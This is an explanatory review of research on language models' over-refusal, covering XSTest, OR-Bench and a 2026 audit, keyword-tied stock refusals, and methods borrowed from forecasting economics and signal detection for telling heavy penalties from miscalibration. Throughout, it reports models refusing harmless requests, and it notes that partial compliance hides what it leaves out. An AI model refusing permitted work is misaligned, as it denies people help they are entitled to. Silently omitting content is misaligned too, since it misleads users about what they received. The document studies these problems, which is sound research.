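Because ordinary prompts trigger few refusals, researchers test models on harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest contains 250 of these, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another uses figures of speech, and another asks about violence in video games. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person instead of a Python process, so that a model can't get a perfect score by obeying every request.

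Röttger and colleagues classified each response by hand as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might contain a warning that killing time at the airport is unsafe, followed by suggestions for how to do it.

| Model | Safe prompts refused fully | Safe prompts refused partly | Unsafe prompts refused fully | Unsafe prompts refused partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
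| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

Meta's original system prompt more than doubled Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts and hardly affected its refusals of unsafe ones. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism. GPT-4 did better on both safe and unsafe requests than Mistral did with a safety prompt, so it was better at telling them apart. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

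XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated prompt writing to produce 80,000 prompts. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewrite was safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed were toxic, so refusing a few of them is correct. The benchmark also has a hard set of about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models had refused, and about 600 toxic prompts.

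Both benchmarks mainly count refusals, so a careful partial answer is hard to score. *FalseReject* (2025), which tested 29 models, puts safe partial compliance in a separate category. For toxic prompts, its safety measure counts both safe partial compliance and direct refusal as successes.

### How far over-refusal has declined

Most developers' models refused less over time on OR-Bench's hard set:

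| Earlier model | Safe prompts refused | Later model | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (first version) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates overstate refusal in ordinary use, because the hard set contains only prompts that models had already refused. They probably overstate the decline too, because the selection didn't use refusals from models released later. Of all 80,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73% and the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%.

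Fewer refusals can also mean that a model has become more permissive with toxic prompts as well as safe ones. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of toxic prompts, which made it less safe than its predecessors. Gemini, by contrast, refused more toxic prompts and more safe ones. The GPT-4 models were a clearer improvement, since they refused many more toxic prompts than the 2024 GPT-3.5 Turbo and about as few safe ones.

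Developers have also tried to reduce over-refusal directly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta measured false refusals alongside unsafe answers and added borderline examples to the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, so developers of small models may have to accept more false refusals. Lambert argues in *Over Optimization* that the refusals of 2023 reflected developers' guidelines for choosing data and the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities, and weren't an inevitable result of RLHF.

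### The 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. They ran OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about demographic groups, collecting more than 7 million responses. Llama 3.3 70B sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
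|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 7B rarely refused anything, while Airavata refused often and still gave many unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave few unsafe answers and refused few harmless prompts, so a model can be safe on these prompts without much over-refusal. But refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts here but 69.3% of Cui and colleagues' hard set.

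In their audit, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03) and concluded that the two errors are independent. This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of toxic prompts and refusals of safe ones. If models traded one error for the other that consistently, the audit's correlation should have been strongly negative.

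The audit's own figures suggest a weak tradeoff. Airavata strongly influences the result, and without it the correlation is about −0.4. The rank correlation across all 21 models is about −0.3. Measurement error probably weakened the observed relationship. When Qwen 2.5 32B served as a second judge, its over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly with the first judge's (r = 0.99), but the correlation for harmful compliance rates was only 0.36.

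Refusal rates on one of the demographic sets were similar within a family of models. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that a developer's later training matters more than a model's size or design. Stable rates could mean that developers kept the same penalties, or just that they reused their data. The comparison covered few generations, and the differences between families weren't statistically significant. On OR-Bench, however, Llama's rate fell by two thirds between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

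The audit left out commercial models, and its newest models date from early 2025. Its low rates for Qwen therefore show what a small open model could achieve by then, not the rates of the leading systems of late 2026.

### What users and reward models prefer

Developers can also choose how a model declines. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate responses to requests with an assigned motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a group. GPT-4o wrote each response in one of five styles:

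- a direct refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable detail and doesn't mention that anything is missing
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, whether or not the motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

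Zheng and colleagues then scored the same styles with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. When the motive was malicious, several graders scored direct refusal highest. They often scored partial compliance lowest among the ways of declining, although users liked it best. But the scores shifted toward full and partial compliance when a request looked harmless and the motive was innocent, and two of the reward models scored full compliance highest for requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive.

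The reward models thus rated outright refusal more favorably than people did, mainly when the motive was malicious. This may not be a fault, because the participants were rating their own experience, and someone playing a frustrated wrongdoer has no reason to consider the victim. The low scores for partial compliance are more revealing, because that style also withholds the dangerous details. A policy trained on these scores would get little reward for anything between a full answer and a refusal, and the nine language models in the study rarely gave such responses.

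Partial compliance is a kind of hedge, so this result contrasts with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models tend to favor vague answers to ordinary questions. Users may like partial compliance partly because they don't notice that anything is missing. A developer who cares about honesty might therefore prefer a model whose answers disclose what they leave out.

### Stock refusals tied to words

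A model can also refuse too much because it has learned to react to particular words. Röttger and colleagues suggested this explanation for Llama 2. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful prompts during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse any prompt containing the word, whatever the prompt means. It would then be failing to tell safe requests from harmful ones, which could happen even if graders penalized needless refusals and harmful help equally.

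Kim and Kim (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Refuse without Refusal*. They divided the usual refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, varying which parts of the refusal they used to answer the harmful prompts. The models learned only by imitating these examples, so no grader penalized either kind of error.

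Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts with both parts included and 71% with the rationale alone. The effect on safety was small, as compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end also raised compliance with safe prompts, from 39% to 60%.

Even a friendly opening had a similar effect. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", the model complied with only 44% of the safe prompts. Varying the refusal statement among 15 wordings raised compliance to 55%, still well below the rate with the rationale alone. Repetition therefore seems to cause part of the drop in compliance, whatever the repeated words are.

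The keyword experiment tested whether a stock refusal becomes tied to particular words. Kim and Kim used 256 harmful prompts that contained "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with about 51 for each word. They trained five versions of the model. Each version saw the refusal statement only on prompts with one of the words, and a rationale alone on the rest. They then tested every version on 50 harmless prompts for each word. The table gives the share that the models answered, with an average for the four versions that had the statement on a different word:

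| Word in the harmless prompt | No refusal statements in training | Statement on a different word | Statement on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Each version did worst, compared with the other four, on the word that the statement had accompanied. The average gap was 11 percentage points. If the words made no difference, this pattern would have less than a 1% chance of occurring. The result for "money" is weaker than it looks, because compliance fell to 42% even when the statement accompanied a different word. Only the further drop of six points, or three prompts out of 50, was specific to "money".

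A similar association could explain some of the audit's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset than in the helpfulness half. They also trained three older models on the data and found that exaggerated caution varied with the demographic group in the prompt.

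Refusals can also spread without a fixed template. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. As the models refused more toxic prompts, they also refused more harmless lookalikes, at a rate that passed 20%. The researchers also measured how much training on one prompt would change the response to another. By this measure, toxic prompts and their lookalikes remained very similar throughout training, so learning to refuse one kind carried over to the other.

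### Which explanation fits which observations

Penalties should have no effect when a model is certain that a request is safe. Yet Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, even though its reply acknowledged the fictional setting with the phrase "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues point out that people use fiction to disguise harmful requests, so refusing a request to stage a massacre for television may be a reasonable tradeoff. Llama 2's refusal, without its system prompt, to help a user beat a partner at checkers is harder to defend. An association with the word "beat" is a more natural explanation for it than a penalty. Kim and Kim's results also support the word-based explanation, since their training included no penalty.

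The penalty account better explains why evasive answers scored well, because learned associations between words and stock phrases don't explain what raters prefer. Anthropic's raters chose failed answers over toxic ones, and the harmlessness ratings of an increasingly evasive assistant fell once raters were told to prefer thoughtful replies.

System prompts offer more ambiguous support. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful as well as safe, its refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10. The models weren't retrained, so they can't have learned new associations. The instruction may have made them refuse on weaker evidence of harm, much as a higher penalty would. But Röttger and colleagues suspect that such instructions activate existing sensitivities to words, because the resulting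 refusals are so inconsistent. With a safety prompt, Mistral declined to justify discrimination against Romani people but readily justified discrimination against disabled people.

Several of the best-known observations fit both accounts. Llama 2's false refusals grew with the amount of safety data, which could have made refusal more rewarding or strengthened its association with words like "bomb". GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of both safe and toxic prompts fell. OpenAI could have reduced the penalty for harmful help, or weakened a habit of refusing that the model applied to both kinds of prompt. Constitutional AI changed the grader, but it also fine-tuned the model on thoughtful rewrites instead of canned refusals.

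The two causes may also act in sequence. When graders penalize harmful help heavily, the model scores better by refusing, and a stock phrase is the easiest refusal to learn. If the model then learns to associate the phrase with certain words, it may keep refusing harmless requests that contain them even after the developer reduces the penalty.

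## Why biased outputs alone cannot reveal their cause

A refusal caused by a heavy penalty can look exactly like one caused by a learned association with a word, and abstentions are just as ambiguous.

### Two models that behave identically

Suppose model A is perfectly calibrated and acts on a penalty ratio of 3, so it answers when its chance of being right is above 75%. Model B treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it answers when it estimates its chance of being right at above 50%. But B is underconfident and always estimates its odds at a third of their true value, so when its true chance is 75% (odds of 3), it estimates 50% (odds of 1).

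| True chance of being right | A's estimate | A's choice | B's estimate | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Abstain | 33% | Abstain |
| 70% | 70% | Abstain | 44% | Abstain |
| 80% | 80% | Answer | 57% | Answer |
| 90% | 90% | Answer | 75% | Answer |

Both models answer a question exactly when they have more than a 75% chance of getting it right. A researcher who saw only their choices could not tell them apart, even though only model A is responding to an asymmetric penalty.

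More generally, suppose a model divides the true odds by k and acts on a penalty ratio of λ. It answers when the true odds exceed k × λ, so its choices reveal only the product. That product is 3 for both A (k = 1, λ = 3) and B (k = 3, λ = 1). A third model, C, could overconfidently double the true odds (k = ½) and act on a ratio of 6, and it would also answer above 75%.

The three models need different corrections. Reducing the ratio to 1 would lower A's threshold to 50% and C's to 33%, but leave B's unchanged. Making the estimates accurate would lower B's threshold to 50% and leave A's unchanged, but raise C's to 86%, so C would abstain more than before.

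Researchers can easily overlook mistaken beliefs as a cause of biased decisions. An employer who rejects most applicants from one group may dislike the group, may know that its members are on average less qualified, or may wrongly believe that they are. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag et al., 2019) reviewed economists' empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018. Most papers tried to separate dislike from accurate beliefs, but fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

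### Why standard tests of forecasters fail

Economists met the same problem when they tested whether professional forecasters were rational. The usual test, from a 1969 paper by Mincer and Zarnowitz, fits the equation

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

to a forecaster's record. If a is 0 and b is 1, the forecasts are unbiased. Many forecasters failed this test and others like it, and economists often drew the conclusion that Zellner criticized, that the forecasters were irrational.

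These tests assume that the forecaster minimizes squared error, which penalizes high and low forecasts equally. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that when the penalty is strongly asymmetric, the standard test can reject a perfectly rational forecaster 90% of the time.

The test can also miss real mistakes. Suppose a garage underestimates every repair by two days and then adds two days to avoid complaints. Its promises will be right on average, so the test will find nothing wrong. Elliott and colleagues calculated that a bias of 3.5 standard errors, which would normally be obvious, can be almost undetectable if the forecaster's penalties are asymmetric enough.

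### Estimating the penalty from the errors

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), the same economists turned the procedure around. They assumed that the forecaster was rational and worked out which penalties would explain the errors. Their family of loss functions is

loss = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^p,

where e is again the outcome minus the forecast, and 1(e < 0) equals 1 when the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore α|e|^p for a forecast that was too low and (1 − α)|e|^p for one that was too high. With p = 1 this is lin-lin loss. With p = 2 and α = 0.5 it is half the squared error, which leads to the same forecasts as the standard assumption.

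A rational forecaster can't reduce the expected loss by adjusting the forecast in response to anything already known. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero turns this into a condition on the errors:

E[v × (1(e < 0) − α) × |e|^(p − 1)] = 0.

Here v is any piece of information the forecaster had at the time, such as last quarter's error, or the constant 1, which represents no particular information. With v = 1 and p = 1, the condition reduces to E[1(e < 0)] = α, so the estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high.

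Suppose a garage promises completion times for ten repairs, with these errors in days (actual time minus promised time):

| Type of repair | Errors | Promises that were too long |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | −3, −2, −4, −2, −3 | 5 of 5 |
| Bodywork | −1, −1, −1, +2, +1 | 3 of 5 |

Eight of the ten promises were too long, so the estimate of α is 0.8. If the garage is rational and has lin-lin loss, its loss from a day of lateness is four times its loss from a day of earliness (0.8/0.2). With p = 2, the estimate is the share of the total error that came from promises that were too long, which is 17 of 20 days, or 0.85. That implies a ratio of 5.7.

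Ten forecasts are very weak evidence of asymmetry. If each forecast were equally likely to be too long or too short, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

### One penalty for all the information

With v = 1 alone, any record has some α that explains it, so the method can reject rationality only when it uses more information. In the example, the garage knew in advance whether each job was for an engine or bodywork. The engine repairs imply an α of 1.0 and the bodywork repairs an α of 0.6. If lateness is equally bad for both, a rational garage would have shortened its promises for engines relative to bodywork.

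The J-test checks whether a single α fits all the information within the limits of chance. For lin-lin loss and two groups, a simple version adds up

n × (s − α)² / (α(1 − α))

for each group, where n is the number of forecasts and s is the share that were too high. With α at 0.8, each group contributes 1.25, for a total of 2.5. The test rejects rationality at the 5% level only above 3.84, so the garage passes. If it had the same shares in 40 repairs, the total would be 10 and it would fail.

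The J-test can detect a forecaster who misuses information, but not one who is wrong in the same way everywhere. Suppose a manager, the equivalent of model B, dislikes late and early repairs equally and tries to promise the time that half of all repairs will beat. If the manager is pessimistic and always picks the time that 80% will beat, the estimate of α will be about 0.8 for every kind of job. The J-test will then show no problem, and anyone relying on it will attribute the manager's pessimism to a fear of being late.

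### What the forecasters' records showed

Elliott and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of growth in the value of US output, before adjusting for inflation. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected them quarterly since 1968. They studied the 108 forecasters who had taken part for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average, and 29 failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test at the 5% level.

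The team then ran both versions of the J-test with seven sets of information variables, such as past errors and past growth. With α fixed at 0.5, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed, depending on the set. When α could take any value, most sets produced about as many failures as the five or six expected by chance. Two sets, for example, produced seven and five failures.

Most estimates of α fell between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, predicting too much growth is penalized 1.5 times as heavily as predicting too little. Such a mild asymmetry makes the explanation more credible than if it had required a ratio of 20. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so passing it is weak evidence that a forecaster was rational.

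*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008), the published version of the paper, focuses on inflation and real output growth. Its results suggest that forecasters especially disliked overpredicting growth and underpredicting inflation.

The Livingston survey, another collection of economic forecasts, records where each forecaster works. Elliott and colleagues expected academics to have less reason than industry economists to shade their forecasts. At the 10% level, the test with α fixed at 0.5 rejected none of the six academics, one of 12 industry economists and six of 15 bank economists. This pattern is consistent with penalties causing the bias, but the groups are tiny, and academics and bankers may also hold different beliefs.

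Forecasts of government budget deficits show a larger asymmetry. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), an early draft of the paper on the method, examined 20 years of forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, 15 or 17 of the 20 forecasts for the current year predicted a larger deficit than occurred. Under lin-lin loss, those counts imply that the loss from underestimating a deficit was 3 or 5.7 times the loss from overestimating it by the same amount. Across all the study's forecasts, including some from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), letting α vary reduced rejections from 36 to 7.

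Political pressure could well have made the penalties for the two errors unequal. But IMF economists who were sincerely too gloomy about public finances would have produced the same counts.

### What the method assumes

The estimate of α depends on the chosen family of losses. In this family, the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error, but missing a recession may be worse than making an equally large error in a boom. Wang and Lee (2013), in *Asymmetric Loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, point out that Patton and Timmermann could fully rationalize the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts by letting the loss depend on the outcome as well. A more flexible family makes it easier to explain any set of forecasts as rational, so passing the test is weaker evidence that the forecaster is rational.

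The method also assumes that penalties stay the same over time. Wang and Lee estimated α over the whole history of the Federal Reserve's forecasts and of the professional survey, and most estimates were near 0.5. When they used a ten-year moving window, the degree and even the direction of the asymmetry changed. For example, growth forecasts were consistently too low in the 1990s, while inflation forecasts were consistently too high in the 1980s and 1990s. Similarly, a researcher who pooled outputs from an overcautious version of a language model and a later, reckless one might find no overall bias.

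Finally, the researcher has to choose information that the forecaster had and used. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, note that six candidate variables can form 63 sets, and that the estimate of α is very sensitive to the choice. Invalid variables can make the estimate wrong no matter how much data the researcher collects. It is hard to say what information was available to a language model, because the relevant facts may be anywhere in its training data.

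### Yes-or-no decisions

The method needs numerical forecasts, which can be slightly too high or too low. A model that answers or abstains makes a yes-or-no decision, and its error rate doesn't reveal the penalty in the same way. If 90% of its answers are right, its threshold for answering might be an 85% chance of being right, with most answers just above it, or a 50% chance, with most answers far above it.

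Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when yes-or-no decisions do reveal the penalties behind them. If the decision maker knows the true probabilities and acts on them optimally, the decisions switch at a threshold probability. A researcher who also knows the probabilities can find that threshold and calculate the penalty ratio from it.

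The decisions must include cases near the threshold. If a model has either a 5% or a 99% chance of being right on every question, and answers only in the second case, any threshold between 5% and 99% fits its behavior. The penalty ratio could then be anything from 0.05 to 99. Locating the threshold twice as precisely takes twice as many decisions. The number needed also doubles if cases near the threshold are half as common.

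Laidlaw and Russell also show that a researcher can sometimes recover the penalties of a decision maker who is not optimal, such as a doctor who ignores part of a patient's record. This works only if the doctor makes the best use of the rest of the record. Model B doesn't meet this condition, because it misjudges the information it uses. Laidlaw and Russell's basic method would find a threshold of 75% for both A and B, so it would get B's penalty ratio wrong.

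*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) addresses the opposite question of when yes-or-no decisions prove that someone's predictions are wrong. Its main example is New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based partly on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

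Two conditions make mistakes detectable:

- Some of the defendant's characteristics must affect only the judge's estimate of risk, and not how bad the judge considers each error. Otherwise, a judge who detained low-risk defendants and released high-risk ones could simply have different priorities for the two groups.
- The researcher must have useful limits on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. Otherwise, the judge might have had private information that justified every detention. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so Rambachan could derive limits by comparing judges.

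Under these conditions, a judge makes a detectable mistake if released defendants in one group fail to appear in court more often than detained defendants in another group possibly could have if released. The two groups must be alike in the characteristics that may affect the judge's priorities. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges made such mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants.

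The second condition is easier to meet with a language model. A researcher can force it to answer the questions it abstained on, as Che and colleagues did, and see how often it is right. The first condition is harder to meet, because a model may have learned to treat errors about medicine as worse than errors about football. If it abstains on medical questions it has an 80% chance of getting right but answers football questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, it is making a mistake only if errors in both subjects are equally bad.

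Even when both conditions hold, this test detects only decisions that no set of penalties could explain. Model B would pass because a calibrated model with a penalty ratio of 3 would make the same choices.

### A more general limit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem doesn't depend on any particular kind of decision. They explain an agent's behavior using a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the agent's errors and biases.

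For any behavior and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior. A model that refuses every request could therefore have any reward function, including one that rewards only helping.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the cause. Three useless explanations are always among the simplest: the agent may be following a fixed rule with no reward, perfectly maximizing a reward for doing whatever it does, or perfectly minimizing the negative of that reward. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. Explanations that people find reasonable are probably more complex than the useless ones, though the argument for this is informal.

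The result applies even if the researcher knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data can't solve the problem. It depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that made the right explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need normative assumptions about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as rational. Elliott and colleagues make one when they suppose forecasters use their information well.

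### Measurements that can break the tie

Further experiments can separate A from B if the researcher accepts modest assumptions about how the models respond. The table gives the expected results of three experiments.

| Experiment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for its chance of being right when the true chance is 75% | States 75% | States 50% |
| Announce a new scoring rule with λ = 1 | Answers above a true chance of 50% | Answers above a true chance of 75% |
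| Supply an accurate chance of being right for each answer | Answers above 75% | Answers above 50% |

The first experiment depends on the model using the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to check this. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, so that one reply couldn't influence the other, they asked for a decision about the same patient.

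If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the decision to treat should not help predict illness any further. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of disease but treats only some of them. If the treated patients turn out to be ill more often, the model had information that it left out of the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, though they were small in the strongest models. The check needs no assumption about the size of the penalties, but it requires them to be the same for every patient, much as Rambachan's first condition does.

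A model can pass this check and still misstate its probabilities. Suppose A bases its decisions on accurate probabilities but has learned to sound modest. It states 50% whenever it estimates 75%, and lowers its other estimates in a similar way. Each stated value still corresponds to exactly one real estimate, so the decision adds no information beyond the stated value, and A would pass and look just like B. A researcher therefore needs other evidence of what the model believes, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or the results of one of the other experiments.

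The second experiment works only if the researcher announces the actual penalties. Telling the models only that the penalty for errors has doubled would double the odds each one requires before answering, from 3 to 6, which would raise both thresholds from 75% to 86%. The announced rule must also replace the one from training. If A continued to treat the penalty for errors as three times the announced one, it would still answer only above 75% and look like B.

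Researchers can test whether a model abstains because it underestimates its chance of being right by telling it that chance. If the model is told that its answer has a 70% chance of being right, it should answer if it had abstained only because its own estimate was too low, but still abstain if it requires more than 70% confidence. This assumes that the model accepts the figure instead of averaging it with its own. Researchers can also state the penalties, so that the model only has to do the arithmetic. If it still abstains at 70% when the threshold is 50%, a poor estimate of its knowledge can't be the reason. It may have failed to apply the rule, or it may have kept a habit of abstaining or an aversion to errors from training.

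Comparing a model before and after training can show where its caution came from. Suppose a calibrated model answers when its chance of being correct is above 50% before training, but only when that chance is above 75% afterward. If its confidence estimates have stayed the same, its threshold for answering has risen, as A's would. If it now estimates 50% when its true chance is 75%, it has become underconfident, like B. Other parts of the training could have caused either change, so the researcher also needs a second run that differs only in the penalty, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

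The second run matters because a penalty can also cause underconfidence. If the model's estimates fall when λ is 3 but not when λ is 1, the penalty is the original cause, even though the trained model makes decisions the way B does. Telling the trained model about a milder rule would not correct its low estimates, but retraining it with a smaller penalty might prevent them.

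## Separating poor discrimination from a cautious criterion

A model that refuses many harmless requests may be bad at telling them from harmful ones. Or it may tell them apart well but refuse on slight evidence of harm. A heavy penalty for harmful help should produce this second problem. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two problems separately.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates signal detection theory with an observer who must judge whether a scowling person is angry. Angry people tend to scowl harder, but some calm people scowl when they concentrate. The observer therefore needs a criterion, a level of scowling above which to treat the person as angry. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can adjust their criterion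 to the payoffs for different outcomes. An observer who is especially worried about missing real anger should set a low criterion and accept more false alarms. But moving the criterion does not make the observer any better at telling angry people from calm ones.

### Measuring discriminability and criterion

For refusals, the evidence is whatever in a request makes it seem harmful to the model. A refusal of a harmful request is a hit, and a refusal of a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request, then

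d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. At a d′ of 0, the model refuses both kinds equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the model's refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A model with a negative c refuses on weak evidence, and one with a positive c refuses only on strong evidence.

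Röttger and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B show how the calculation works. Without a system prompt, the model fully refused 195 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and 35 of its 250 safe ones, so H is 97.5% and FA is 14%. Since z(97.5%) is 1.96 and z(14%) is −1.08, d′ is 1.96 + 1.08 = 3.04 and c is −½(1.96 − 1.08) = −0.44. The same calculation gives these values for other models and prompts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | d′ | c |
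|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 195 | 35 | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 199 | 95 | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 47 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 175 | 24 | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 195 | 16 | 3.48 | −0.22 |

Meta's system prompt made Llama 2 much more likely to refuse, but no better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Mistral's safety prompt seems to have made its model both more likely to refuse and better at telling the two apart.

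The formulas fail when a model refuses every request of one kind, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. If partial refusals count as refusals, Llama 2 refused all 200 unsafe prompts with or without Meta's prompt, and this correction gives a d′ of 3.34 without Meta's prompt and 2.57 with it. Much of that drop could be an artifact, because once the hit rate can't rise, every extra false alarm lowers d′. A test with only easy unsafe prompts can therefore make a shift in criterion look like a loss of discriminability.

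The sign of c also depends on which response a study counts as a hit. Counting compliance with harmless requests as hits would reverse the sign of c for the same data. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) studied models' predictions about their own behavior, so a negative c there means a tendency to predict refusal, not a tendency to refuse.

### The best criterion

Decision theory gives the best value of c for any set of penalties. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the evidence averages −d′/2 for harmless requests and d′/2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio shows how much more common evidence of strength x is among harmful requests than among harmless ones:

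exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(d′x).

Let π be the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with evidence x is harmful are π/(1 − π) × exp(d′x). Refusing is cheaper when these odds exceed C_r/C_h, where C_r is the cost of refusing a harmless request and C_h the cost of complying with a harmful one. The model should therefore refuse when

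exp(d′x) > (1 − π)/π × C_r/C_h.

The right-hand side is usually written β. It is the odds of harmless to harmful requests, multiplied by C_r/C_h. Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′.

Suppose d′ is 2 and harmful compliance costs 19 times as much as a needless refusal. The best criterion then depends on the base rate:

| Share of requests that are harmful | β | Best c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
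|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | −1.47 | 99% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.47 | −0.37 | 92% | 27% |
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.83 | 57% | 3% |

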